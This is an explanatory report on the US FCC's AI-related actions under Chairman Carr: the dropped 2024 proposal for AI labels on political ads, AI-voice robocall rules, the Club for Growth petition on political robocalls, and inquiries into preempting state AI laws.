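# The US Federal Communications Commission's work on AI under Chairman Brendan Carr, 2025–2026

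## The change of chair and the abandoned rule on AI in political ads

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is an independent US agency that regulates interstate communications by wire and radio. It was created by the Communications Act of 1934, which has been amended many times and is still the source of its powers. The FCC licenses radio and television stations, manages commercial use of the airwaves, oversees telephone companies and applies some rules to cable and satellite television. It does not license websites, streaming services or social media platforms, and Congress has never given it general authority over AI. AI falls under its authority mostly when someone uses it in a television ad, a phone call or another communication that the FCC already regulates.

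The Commission has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. The president nominates members, subject to Senate confirmation, and names one as chair. Three are serving as of December 2026: Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who became chair in January 2025; Olivia Trusty, also a Republican; and Anna Gomez, whom Broadcast Law Blog's *Political Broadcasting* identifies as the sole Democrat.

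The chair has one vote, like every other commissioner, but also runs the staff and decides which drafts the commissioners consider. They vote on some drafts at the monthly public meeting and on others "on circulation", which means that each commissioner votes when he or she chooses and the draft passes once a majority supports it. A chair therefore needs a majority to adopt a rule, but can stop a pending one by never bringing it to a vote.

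FCC documents vary widely in legal force. The agency's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) describes a notice of inquiry as a way to gather information or ideas on a broad subject. A notice of proposed rulemaking proposes new or changed rules for public comment and is the usual step before a binding rule. A declaratory ruling states what existing law means. The FCC used one in 2024 to apply an old robocall law to AI-generated voices.

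Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state law is displaced where Congress has overridden it or where nobody could obey both state and federal law. A federal agency can also preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress gave it. The Supreme Court applied that limit to the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The limit is relevant to Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, in which President Trump told the FCC to consider a standard that would override state AI laws.

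### The "Delete, Delete, Delete" docket

Carr's wider program as chair has been deregulation. In the spring of 2025 the FCC opened a docket, a numbered file for documents and comments on one subject, called "In re: Delete, Delete, Delete", and invited the public to name rules it should abolish. By April 17 the docket held more than 910 submissions, according to TV Technology's *Broadcasters Urge FCC to Hit the Delete Button on Antiquated Regs*. Broadcasters asked for an end to the caps on station ownership, among many other changes. The FCC's fact sheet *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) lists the agency's aims as clearing out old rules, reducing burdens on companies and helping them build networks faster, in line with the president's deregulation policies.

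That summer's deletions were modest. In July the Commission removed rules on telegraphs, rabbit-ear television receivers and phone booths. On August 7 it removed a batch of old broadcast rules, with Gomez dissenting in part (FCC, 2025). Carr (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, tied the August deletions to his "Build America" agenda for faster network construction.

None of these rules concerned AI. The Commission had little on AI to delete, because in the summer of 2024 it still had not adopted a definition of "artificial intelligence", and its plan for AI labels on political ads was only a nonbinding proposal.

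### What the 2024 proposal would have required

Jessica Rosenworcel, the Democrat who chaired the FCC before Carr, announced that plan in May 2024. The commissioners adopted it on circulation on July 10 as a notice of proposed rulemaking, and the agency released the text on July 25 in MB Docket No. 24-211. The vote was 3–2 on party lines, as Communications Daily reported in *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote* (2024). Carr and Nathan Simington, the other Republican then on the Commission, voted against it. The summary in the Federal Register (2024) describes how the rule would have worked.

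Under the proposed rule, a station that agreed to air a political ad would have had to tell the buyer that ads with AI-generated content need an on-air disclosure, and then ask whether the ad contained any. The station could have relied on the answer. The FCC sought comment on what should happen if the buyer never replied, or if a "credible third party" told the station that the buyer's answer was wrong. It also sought comment on ads that arrive inside a network or syndicated program, where the local station never deals with the buyer.

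If the buyer said the ad contained AI-generated content, the station would have had to announce this immediately before or during the ad. Radio stations would have read out a fixed sentence: "The following message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." Television stations could have read out a similar sentence or shown it on screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least four percent of the picture's height. Stations would also have put a matching notice in their online political files, the public records they already keep of requests to buy political airtime. The rule would have covered issue ads, which promote a cause, as well as ads by candidates for federal and state office. The FCC did not propose banning or limiting AI in these ads.

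The proposed rule defined "AI-generated content" as any picture, sound or video that was made with "computational technology or other machine-based system" and showed a person's appearance, speech or behavior, or an event or situation. The definition specifically included AI voices that sound human and AI actors that look human. It did not require the content to be deceptive, so a forged clip of a candidate confessing to a crime would probably have carried the same disclosure as a computer-generated street scene behind a real candidate.

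Besides radio and television stations, the rule would have covered cable operators, satellite television providers and satellite radio, but only for "origination programming", the channels whose content they control. It would also have covered companies that produce programs in a US studio and send them to a foreign station for broadcast back into the United States.

The proposed rule did not cover online platforms because the powers the FCC relied on do not extend to them. Those powers apply to broadcast licensees and to the cable and satellite services that Congress has placed under similar duties. A campaign could have run the same ad with the label on a local station and without it on a streaming service. Swenson's *FCC introduces effectively toothless proposal that would regulate AI everywhere except streaming* (2024) criticized this gap on the day of the announcement.

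### Rosenworcel's case and its legal basis

Rosenworcel presented the rule as a matter of the viewer's right to know. In the announcement, the FCC's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Unveils First Step in New AI Transparency Effort* (2024), she said the Commission wanted consumers to be "fully informed" when advertisers use the technology. The worry was deepfakes, altered recordings that show people saying or doing things they never said or did. The FCC acknowledged that deceptive political ads are much older than AI and that campaigns had long doctored images with Photoshop, but said AI had made convincing fakes faster and cheaper to produce. It gave AI's benefits as a reason to prefer a label to a ban. For example, AI could help a small campaign address voters in several languages in the candidate's own voice.

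For legal authority, the FCC relied on broadcasters' duty to serve the public interest. Since 1960 it had told stations to take reasonable measures against false or misleading material in their broadcasts. Section 303(r) of the Communications Act lets the FCC make rules necessary to carry out the act, a power it had already used to regulate the contests stations run for their audiences. It also cited section 315, which governs candidate ads and political files, and section 317, which requires stations to identify who paid for a program. In her announcement, Rosenworcel also cited the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, a campaign finance law.

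The notice was more tentative than the announcement. In it, the FCC asked whether it had the authority to adopt the rule at all. It acknowledged that section 303(r) does not extend to cable operators, and it asked whether section 315 might support on-air labels for candidate ads only. It was more confident about the First Amendment, tentatively concluding that the rule would survive any level of review because a label stops nobody from speaking and the burden on stations would be small.

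### The objections and the replies

Carr objected mainly that the FCC lacked the power to adopt the rule. In his dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024), he argued that Congress had given the Federal Election Commission (FEC) the exclusive right to administer federal campaign law, including the disclaimers on political ads. He said the FCC's narrow role was to ensure that candidates get equal access to airtime, that stations keep records of the ads and that viewers learn who paid. Because Congress had spelled out those tasks, he argued, the FCC could not use a general clause like section 303(r) to add another. He also noted that courts would not defer to the FCC's reading after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, a June 2024 Supreme Court decision that told judges to interpret unclear statutes for themselves.

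The chair of the FEC, Sean Cooksey, had made much the same argument weeks earlier, in a June 3 letter to Rosenworcel. Cooksey (2024) relied on *Galliano v. United States Postal Service*, a 1988 case in which a federal appeals court barred the Postal Service from imposing its own disclaimers on political mail. He warned of "irreconcilable conflicts" between the two agencies' rules, which a court might have to settle. He also wrote that only one provision of the 2002 campaign law concerns the FCC, and that it only requires the agency to compile information for the FEC.

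Cooksey's vice chair disagreed with him three days later. Weintraub (2024) told Rosenworcel that no single agency could deal with every side of the problem and that rules from both agencies "could complement each other". She cited another provision of the 2002 law, on candidates' statements in their own ads, which Congress had placed in the Communications Act. Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles elections, also called the two agencies' authorities complementary. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in its comment *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) that the FEC's power over disclaimers does not block the FCC. The overlap was partial, because the petition then before the FEC concerned deliberate deception by federal candidates and their agents, while the FCC's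 label would also have applied to state races and issue ads, whether or not anyone was deceived.

*Galliano* is also an imperfect match, since Congress has long given the FCC specific duties over political ads and gave the Postal Service none. But this answers only half of Carr's argument, because even if the FEC's authority is not exclusive, the FCC still needs authority of its own. None of the provisions the FCC cited mentions AI or lets it attach labels to political speech in general. After *Loper Bright*, its position would have been hard to defend in court, especially for issue ads.

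The simpler objection was about timing. Carr pointed out that the comment period would still be open in September, when early voting begins in some states. Cooksey feared that a rule arriving a few weeks before the vote would confuse campaigns and make stations wary of political ads. A spokesman for Rosenworcel replied, in an Associated Press report carried by WABE, that she intended to follow the regulatory process but that "the time to act is now". Cooksey had suggested delaying the effective date until after November 5, which would have resolved his concern about timing without settling whether the rule was a good one.

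Carr's more serious objection was that the rule would cover broadcast ads but not online ones. He argued that viewers do not think about which agency regulates which screen, and that they might take the absence of a label on an online ad to mean that the ad is real. Stations would also carry a burden that their online competitors escaped. This gap was real, and the FCC could not close it. The available reply was Weintraub's argument that an agency should act within its own jurisdiction even if that covers only part of the problem. The FCC also argued that its rule would hold all stations to one requirement while state laws varied widely. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a federal label requirement would not have removed the state ones unless it preempted them.

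Carr had the stronger argument about the definition. The FCC called its wording "straightforward and simple to apply". Carr answered that hardly any modern ad is made without "computational technology", and that lawyers would tell clients to put the label on everything, which would make it useless to viewers. The FCC had asked for alternative definitions, so it could have fixed this problem. Broadcasters wanted it to abandon the plan altogether. iHeartMedia and Cumulus Media were among the companies that filed against the plan, and Radio & Television Business Report's *NAB, Top Radio Groups Unite Against FCC AI Political Ad Plan* quotes a request that the Commission end the proceeding without adopting anything similar.

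Carr raised another legal problem, which also matters for the state laws. Section 315 forbids stations to censor ads by legally qualified candidates, so a station cannot reject such an ad because the campaign used AI. That made it unclear how the FCC could punish a station for airing one without a label. The FCC answered that stations would not have to refuse any ads. A station would ask the buyer whether the ad used AI, rely on the answer and add the disclosure itself. This works if the buyer is honest, but less well if the buyer stays silent or lies, and the FCC had only asked questions about those cases.

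### What became of the proposal

The 2024 election passed without a rule. The FCC moved its deadline for replies to comments from September 19 to October 11, and by early October Carr was saying that he did not expect new rules before the vote, as Neenan reported in *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election* (2024). The FEC had received more than 2,000 comments on the petition before it, according to Cooksey, but in September it declined to write a new rule. It stated instead that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

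In January 2025 the proposal's leading opponent took over the FCC's agenda. Of the three commissioners who had voted for it, only Gomez remains.

The FCC appears to have left the proposal without action, rather than formally withdrawing it. No order has come to light that withdraws the notice, closes Docket 24-211 or adopts a rule. The regulatory agenda that the FCC published in August 2026 lists a separate proceeding on AI and robocalls among its long-term actions, but not the political-ad docket. That absence is weak evidence of inaction, because the published list includes only rules likely to have a significant economic effect on many small businesses.

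Under Carr, the FCC closed 2,048 inactive proceedings at once, as TV Technology reported in *FCC Closes More Than 2,000 Inactive Proceedings*. Radio Online's *FCC Closes More Than 2000 Inactive Proceedings* describes this as separate from "Delete, Delete, Delete". Docket 24-211 could also have closed this way, but whether it did is unclear. It was still taking comments in October 2024, which would have made it an odd choice for a list of inactive proceedings.

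Either way, the proposal imposes no duty on stations because the Commission never adopted it. There is still no federal rule requiring AI labels on political ads.

### The state laws that remain

Carr had warned that the FCC's rule would produce a patchwork of inconsistent requirements, and broadcasters now face one created by state laws. Eleven states had laws on deepfakes in political ads when the FCC published its proposal. By June 2026 more than 30 did, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Most of these laws require a label. Others, such as those in Maryland and Texas, prohibit realistic impersonation meant to deceive voters, and some let people sue over the use of their likeness. Courts have overturned such laws in California and Hawaii on First Amendment grounds because they made no exception for satire.

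In March 2026, an ad of the kind these laws address attacked James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate, with a convincing AI likeness of him. The likeness read his old tweets aloud in what seemed to be his voice and added remarks such as "so true". A small "AI Generated" label sat in one corner. The Nevada Broadcasters Association's *AI in Political Attack Ads*, a reprint of a lawyer's article on the case, told stations to expect more ads like it. The ad appeared on YouTube, where the FCC's rule would not have applied.

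In New York, for example, state law requires a disclosure on political communications that contain deceptive synthetic media, and it exempts media companies from liability for ads they merely carry. But some or all of that protection depends on the station having a policy, disclosed to all its advertisers, that any AI in political ads must comply with state law. To keep full protection, a New York station therefore has to write the policy and send it out before the ads arrive. Under the FCC's plan, it would have asked each buyer about AI as each ad came in.

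Most states with such laws exempt stations that air candidate ads, because federal law forbids stations to refuse them. Brooks Pierce's *States Legislate on Deepfakes in Political Ads* points out that some statutes have no such exemption. In those states, a station could face a penalty for an ad that section 315 requires it to broadcast unaltered. It would have a strong defense that federal law preempts the state's, though it might have to go to court to use it. Ads from outside groups are riskier because stations are free to reject them and so lack that defense. Stations can also face defamation suits if they keep running such an ad after someone has told them it is false.

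## AI-generated voices in phone calls

The FCC has clearer authority over AI in phone calls than in political ads. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) requires callers to get consent before using an autodialer or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" for most calls to cellphones. Anyone who receives an illegal call of this kind, commonly known as a robocall, can sue for $500, or for up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law.

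Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to suggest that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election. In February the commissioners ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). This declaratory ruling left AI voices legal but confirmed that callers who use them need the same consent as other robocallers.

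Callers who use AI-generated voices must identify themselves at the start of the message and give a contact number, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). The report also says that the robocall rules do not cover a common scam, in which a relative's cloned voice begs for money, unless the scammer also uses an autodialer. That is doubtful, because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act applies to calls that use either an autodialer or an artificial voice. Whether the rules apply may make little practical difference, since scammers are unlikely to seek the required consent.

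### The 2024 disclosure proposal

In August 2024, under Rosenworcel, the Commission proposed new disclosure requirements. FCC (2024) described the aim as protecting consumers from abuse of AI in robocalls while leaving room for good uses, such as helping people with disabilities use the phone network. Callers asking for consent would have had to say that the consent covered AI-generated calls. Callers using an AI voice would have had to disclose that at the start of each call.

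The proposed definition of an "AI-generated call" was broad, covering calls and texts whose content came from "computational technology or other machine learning", including predictive algorithms and large language models. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC 2024) objected that the rule was too broad and would impose heavy costs on campaigns. The definition had much the same weakness as the one in the political-ad proposal, since old-fashioned text-to-speech programs also run on computational technology.

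The National Law Review reported that the FCC asked whether it needed a definition, because the TCPA already covers artificial voices. The consent requirement probably does not need one, since the TCPA treats artificial and prerecorded voices alike and a caller needs consent to use either. A disclosure rule would need one, because the duty to disclose would depend on whether the voice was a person's or a machine's.

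Comments on the proposal closed in October 2024, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*. The proposal is still open, but the FCC has not adopted it and lists it as a long-term action on its regulatory agenda, which means the agency expects to take no formal step on it within a year. A House bill, the QUIET Act, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human, but as of May 2026 neither chamber had held a hearing on robocalls in the current Congress. For now, a caller using an AI voice has to say who is calling, but no FCC rule requires the caller to say that the voice is AI.

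### Robocalls under Carr

Carr calls illegal robocalls the FCC's "top consumer protection priority". His measures mostly target the phone companies that carry the calls. In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 companies from its Robocall Mitigation Database, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. Other phone companies must refuse traffic from the removed companies. In October 2025 the Commission proposed that phone companies give people better information about who is calling, a proposal that FCC (2025) presented as the first step in a new campaign. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the Commission voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers.

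The FCC made its most detailed proposal on April 30, 2026. Its rules already require the phone company where a call originates to "know its customers", but do not list the checks the company must make. The *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked whether these companies should have to collect each customer's name, physical address, government-issued identification number and a second phone number. Customers who make many calls might also have to state what the calls are for, such as marketing or a political campaign. The FCC also asked whether companies should verify this information and keep it for four years after a customer leaves.

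The FCC's 2026 notice modeled these checks partly on an August 2024 settlement with Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. Lingo had vouched for false caller ID information, and it agreed to pay $1 million and vet its customers more thoroughly.

Most of the notice consists of questions, but the FCC did propose a base fine of $2,500 for each illegal call that results from poor vetting. At that rate, a company that let through 10,000 illegal calls would face a starting fine of $25 million. However, the FCC cannot go to court to collect its fines and has to refer unpaid ones to the Justice Department. The Congressional Research Service found that neither agency collected any of the robocall penalties imposed in 2023.

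In September 2026 FCC staff also asked for comment on a public scorecard that would rate phone companies on how well they protect customers from robocalls. The ratings might be letter grades or scores out of ten, based on data such as complaints and the share of calls blocked. The staff stressed in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) that the project would create no new rules for phone companies.

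Neither the April proposal nor the scorecard notice treats AI calls as a separate category. In the April proposal, the FCC mentions AI only as a tool that phone companies might use to vet customers, and asks whether companies with effective AI checks should get some protection from enforcement. This approach makes some sense because a company can stop an illegal caller without knowing how the caller made the voice, but it doesn't help the person who answers know that the voice is AI.

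Carr's FCC has also moved to loosen some consumer protections. In the fall of 2025 it published a draft proposal to end the requirements that telemarketers keep their own do-not-call lists and that prerecorded sales calls include an automated way to opt out. Witte (2025), in *The Federal Communications Commission is About to Unleash Unstoppable Robocalls*, objected on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America that the national do-not-call list is no substitute for these company lists, because companies may call people on it who recently bought something from them. The commissioners removed the do-not-call changes before adopting the rest unanimously on October 28, according to Privacy World's *FCC Proposes Amendments to TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2025).

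A year later the Commission changed its rules on withdrawing consent. A 2024 rule that the FCC had repeatedly delayed would have required callers, starting in January 2027, to treat a "stop" reply to one kind of message as ending all their robocalls and robotexts to that person. An order released on October 1, 2026 replaced that rule before it took effect. The order lets callers treat a "stop" reply to an informational message as covering only that category, so a bank customer who opts out of low-balance alerts might still get payment reminders. A "stop" reply to a marketing message still ends all marketing from that caller. Wiley Rein's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) gives November 25 as the effective date.

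The order also lets callers choose a single way for people to withdraw consent, such as a website, if they disclose it clearly. Callers previously had to accept any reasonable method. Someone who tells a conversational AI voice to stop calling would expect that to work, but the caller may be free to ignore the request if it has named a website as the only method.

### The Club for Growth petition

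On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group that spends heavily on elections, asked the FCC to let political callers call cellphones with artificial or prerecorded voices without the recipient's consent. The request expressly includes AI-generated voices. The exemption would cover noncommercial political calls by any group, including campaigns and political action committees of either party.

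The petition asks the FCC to waive section 64.1200(a)(1)(iii) of its own rules, which requires consent for these calls, and to grant an exemption from section 227(b)(1)(A)(iii) of the Communications Act, the part of the TCPA that the rule is based on. The exemption is more important. The FCC can waive its own rule, but without the exemption, the statute would still prohibit the calls and the people who received them could still sue.

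In return, the group proposed limiting each caller to three calls to the same person in 30 days and requiring callers to stop within ten days of a request. The FCC already allows noncommercial robocalls to home landlines without consent, up to three in 30 days, so the petition would bring the cellphone rules close to the landline rules.

The FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau opened the petition to comment on September 4, with comments due by October 5 and replies by October 19. The commissioners did not vote on this step, and the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) does not endorse the petition. The same notice sought comment on another petition, which asks the FCC to tighten the law by treating some mass-texting systems as autodialers even if a person clicks "send" for each message.

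A ruling could have come as early as late October, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). On October 30, the Electronic Privacy Information Center was still urging the FCC to deny the request. The FCC does not appear to have ruled by early December, a month after the November 3 election. The consent requirement therefore still applies. The petition could still affect later elections, since the bureau's description of it mentions no end date.

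### The arguments over political calls

The FCC lets through some calls about deliveries, bank accounts and medical appointments without consent. David McIntosh, the Club for Growth's president, argues that it should treat political speech the same way, and that talking to a voter deserves at least as much constitutional protection as notifying a customer about a delivery. The group also says that automated calls would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and help pollsters reach more people.

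Political calls differ from the bank, medical and delivery calls that the FCC has exempted from its consent requirement, which weakens the comparison. The 2015 bank and medical exemptions limited the subjects of calls and covered only numbers that customers or patients had provided themselves. Banks could send up to three alerts per event over three days, and medical callers could make one call a day, up to three a week. Delivery companies could generally send one notice per package. In each case the person had some dealings with the caller and probably wanted the information, but a voter may never have heard of the group that is calling. Campaigns can also call cellphones without consent if a volunteer dials the number and does the talking.

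The proposed limits would do little for a voter whom many groups want to reach, as Rouzer (2026) argued for the National Consumer Law Center in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*. If ten groups each make their allowed three calls in 30 days, the voter gets 30 calls. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, Americans received an average of about 13 robocalls of all kinds in April 2026. Not every group would use its full allowance, but a close race could involve far more than ten groups.

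Asking the groups to stop might not help much either. If the voter objects during the first call from each of the ten groups, each group could still make its other two calls within the ten days it has to comply, and the voter would still get all 30 calls. The requests would prevent only later rounds of calls. An overall limit per voter would work better, but groups would have to share records of whom they had called.

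EPIC argues that an unwanted political call invades privacy at least as much as an unwanted sales call. This is a strong objection, because the consent requirement was meant to protect privacy.

The dispute over deception is harder to settle. Gomez told the Associated Press that the exemption would bring "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026) also reports her warning of chaos close to the vote. Some state and federal laws against voter intimidation and deception would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington policy group, argues that the exemption could weaken a major deterrent.

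Two earlier cases suggest that he is partly right. After the fake Biden calls, the FCC proposed a $6 million fine against the political consultant behind them for falsifying caller ID (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). An exemption from the consent requirement would not have affected that charge. But in 2020 two conservative activists sent robocalls to voters in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million for calling cellphones without consent. An exemption like the one the Club for Growth wants might have left the agency without a case against them.

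Rouzer also warns that AI systems make things up, flatter the people they talk to, and could push voters towards extremism. The claim about extremism is speculative. A more concrete problem is that an AI voice that holds a conversation may tell each voter something different, whereas a recorded message is the same for everyone, so journalists and opponents can check it. Because the FCC never adopted the 2024 proposal, its rules would not require these callers to disclose that the voice was AI unless the Commission made disclosure a condition of the exemption.

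### What the FCC can legally exempt

The TCPA expressly allows the FCC to exempt calls to cellphones from the consent requirement. This power does not exclude political calls, but it covers only calls that are "not charged to the called party". The FCC may also impose conditions to protect privacy. Since 2019, Congress has required each exemption to specify who may call, whom they may call and how many times each caller may call the same person.

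The first condition could be a practical obstacle. For the bank and medical exemptions, the FCC required that calls not count against the minutes in a customer's phone plan either. Unlimited plans have made this less of a problem, but some people still pay by the minute, and a group calling from a voter list would not usually know who they are. A three-call limit would meet the requirement for a numerical limit, but it is much less clear that it would protect privacy, because it applies separately to every group.

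The Constitution is a bigger obstacle. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants who wanted to make robocalls to cellphones challenged the TCPA's ban. Congress had added an exemption in 2015 for calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Six justices agreed that the exemption violated the First Amendment because it favored debt-collection calls over political and other speech. But seven justices agreed to remove the exemption and keep the ban, so the consultants still could not make their calls.

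An exemption for political calls would have a similar flaw. Whether a call needed consent would depend on its subject, so under the reasoning of the lead opinion in *Barr*, a court would apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding First Amendment test. The government would have to show a compelling reason for allowing an AI call about a candidate but not one from a charity seeking donations. The First Amendment generally prevents the government from favoring one subject over another, even when the favored subject is politics, which has strong constitutional protection. The FCC would also have to decide which calls are political, which would be difficult when a group mixes advocacy with fundraising or polling.

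McIntosh has a point, since the existing exemptions also depend on what a call is about. But a court that agreed with him might follow *Barr* and strike down the delivery and bank exemptions instead of creating one for campaigns. An exemption for all noncommercial calls would be easier to defend because it would not single out politics, but it would let through many more calls.

Even if the FCC granted the petition, judges would not have to accept its reading of the law. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a medical practice had sued over unwanted faxes, which the TCPA also restricts. The trial court believed it had to follow an FCC ruling that faxes received through an online service were not covered. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that a trial court in such a case must interpret the statute for itself, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

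The decision also applies to the 2024 ruling on AI voices, so a company sued over AI calls can now argue that the FCC was wrong. That argument would probably fail, because a computer-generated voice is "artificial" in the ordinary sense of the word. The October 2026 order on withdrawing consent may be easier to challenge. The TCPA does not define consent or explain how to withdraw it, so a judge could decide that a person who clearly tells a caller to stop has withdrawn consent, even if the caller had chosen a different method for doing so.

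An exemption for political calls would have a somewhat stronger legal basis than an ordinary FCC interpretation, because Congress expressly gave the agency the power to make exemptions. A judge could still find that this one did not meet the conditions in the statute. A group that had relied on it to make 100,000 calls could then face a class action for $50 million, at the minimum of $500 a call.

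## The 2025 inquiries into state AI laws as barriers to networks

States kept passing AI laws while the FCC left its own AI disclosure proposals unfinished. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan, a list of policies meant to keep the United States ahead in AI, to ask the FCC to assess whether state AI rules get in the way of the work that the Communications Act gives it.

This was an instruction to evaluate state laws, not to preempt them. The task was also fairly narrow, because a state AI law can cost a phone company money without interfering with the FCC's work. A state ban on using AI to detect illegal robocalls would be a clearer case of interference, since the FCC relies on phone companies to help stop those calls.

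On September 16, 2025, Carr spoke publicly about using the Communications Act against state AI rules. On September 30, the commissioners adopted two documents that formally raised the idea, though both were mainly about building permits.

### An AI question in two permitting dockets

The permitting documents were part of Carr's Build America agenda, which he announced in July. The FCC described it in a press release (FCC, 2025) as a program to expand high-speed internet, free up airwaves, cut red tape, improve security and strengthen the workforce. By September the agency had advanced plans to speed up the replacement of copper phone lines, give companies easier access to utility poles and change its environmental reviews.

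The next issue was permits, which a company usually needs from a city, county or state to lay fiber under a street or attach an antenna to a lamppost. Network companies had told the FCC that slow approvals and high fees were delaying or stopping projects.

AI services need fast networks, so slow permits could hold back AI. Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, supported faster wireline construction as necessary to the country's goal of "winning the AI race". FCC (2026) likewise said that a separate proposal on network subsidies would help American leadership in AI. Phone companies also use AI to run their networks, so state limits on AI could hold back the networks. The Action Plan's task concerned only this second connection, because it was about state AI laws.

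The FCC was asking whether state AI laws could impede networks, but it did not always separate this from the question of whether state and local broadband laws could impede AI. To support its statement that wireless companies face a "complex landscape" of state AI rules, it cited a letter from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. According to the FCC's summary, CTIA had asked it to consider whether state and local broadband laws could impede the development of AI.

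### What the FCC asked

The first document, the FCC's *Build America* (2025), is a notice of inquiry on wireline networks in WC Docket No. 25-253. Most of its more than 60 paragraphs are about permit delays and fees. The AI question is one sentence in paragraph 53, where the FCC invited comment on any other state or local requirements that block service. The FCC asked if it should consider whether laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" prohibit or effectively prohibit wireline telecommunications services. In the preceding sentence, it asked the same question about laws that make carriers keep offering old-fashioned voice service.

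The second document, FCC (2025), is a notice of proposed rulemaking on wireless networks in WT Docket No. 25-276. The FCC discussed AI in paragraphs 75 to 78 but proposed no rule on it. The attached draft rule text deals with changes to disguised cell towers, such as those built to look like pine trees.

The wireless questions were even broader than the wireline one. The FCC asked whether state and local AI regulations might effectively prohibit companies from providing wireless service "using AI technologies". It asked how AI tools improve service and make better use of the airwaves, and whether state rules are too broad or might prevent companies from building AI infrastructure. In paragraph 77, it also asked commenters to "provide legal theories" for preempting these rules under Sections 253 and 332(c)(7) of the Communications Act.

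The FCC was asking the public for both evidence of a problem with state AI laws and a legal basis for solving it. On other issues in the wireless notice, it supplied its own evidence, including the conditions that Ventura County, California, puts on renewing tower permits and a temporary ban on 5G in Keene, New Hampshire. It also tentatively concluded that it should preempt certain local fees.

The AI paragraphs do not name any state law. The FCC cited figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures showing that every state had introduced AI legislation in 2025, and that 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted or enacted more than 75 measures. These figures show that states were legislating on AI, but not that any of their laws had affected a network.

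The *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025) from the law firm HWG called the FCC's questions broad requests that gave companies a chance to shape the agency's thinking on AI.

All three commissioners supported the wireless notice, and each issued a separate statement on each document. Carr called the September 30 meeting the "Permitting Reform Edition" of his agenda. In his wireline statement, he described visiting a crew laying fiber in Malvern, Arkansas. Trusty (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, argued that the FCC has a duty to step in when state or local interests delay access to connectivity, and gave Section 253 as an example. Gomez's remark about the AI race was about building networks and did not endorse preempting state AI laws. She added that companies must be held accountable for affordable and reliable service.

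### How Section 253 works

Congress passed Section 253 as part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which was meant to end local telephone monopolies. Section 253(a) bars any state or local legal requirement that prohibits a company from providing a telecommunications service, or has "the effect of prohibiting" it.

A telecommunications service is, roughly, one that carries customers' messages wherever they choose and is sold to the public. Ordinary phone service qualifies, but an AI chatbot does not. Internet access is harder to classify. The FCC holds that Section 253 protects a fiber line that can carry phone service even if it also carries internet traffic. Some cities disagree, arguing that the section does not cover a network used only for broadband.

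A law can violate Section 253(a) without banning anything outright. In its 2018 Small Cell Order, the FCC reaffirmed that a law has a prohibitive effect if it "materially inhibits" a company's ability to compete in a fair and balanced legal environment. Under the order, a law can have this effect by keeping a company from improving its service or introducing a new one, even where customers already have coverage.

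This last point matters for AI because wireless companies use AI to improve existing networks. In the 2025 wireless notice, the FCC asked whether to write the point into its rules and list coverage, capacity, speed and reliability among the improvements that a state may not prevent. Such a rule would make it easier to challenge a state AI law, even though it would not mention AI.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of the 2018 order in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020). But that ruling came four years before *Loper Bright*, and another court could now read "effect of prohibiting" more narrowly than the FCC does.

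A law that fails the test can still survive under one of two exceptions. Section 253(b) protects state requirements that are necessary for purposes such as public safety and welfare, the quality of phone service and the rights of consumers, as long as they are competitively neutral, meaning they cannot favor one company over its rivals. Section 253(c) protects the power of state and local governments to manage their streets and other public rights-of-way and to charge fair and reasonable compensation for their use. This second exception would rarely help an AI law, because AI laws usually don't regulate the use of public rights-of-way.

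If no exception applies, Section 253(d) requires the FCC to preempt the law, but only after notice and public comment, and only "to the extent necessary" to fix the violation. A company can petition for preemption, or the FCC can start the process itself. The FCC has used this power against exclusive local franchises, rules that shielded rural phone companies from competition, and duplicate fees for using the same streets.

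The FCC also says it can issue a declaratory ruling that a whole category of state laws violates Section 253(a). This would be the quicker way to challenge AI laws, because one ruling could affect many states. But the laws in the category would need to affect phone service in similar ways, and state AI laws cover subjects as different as election deepfakes and hiring software.

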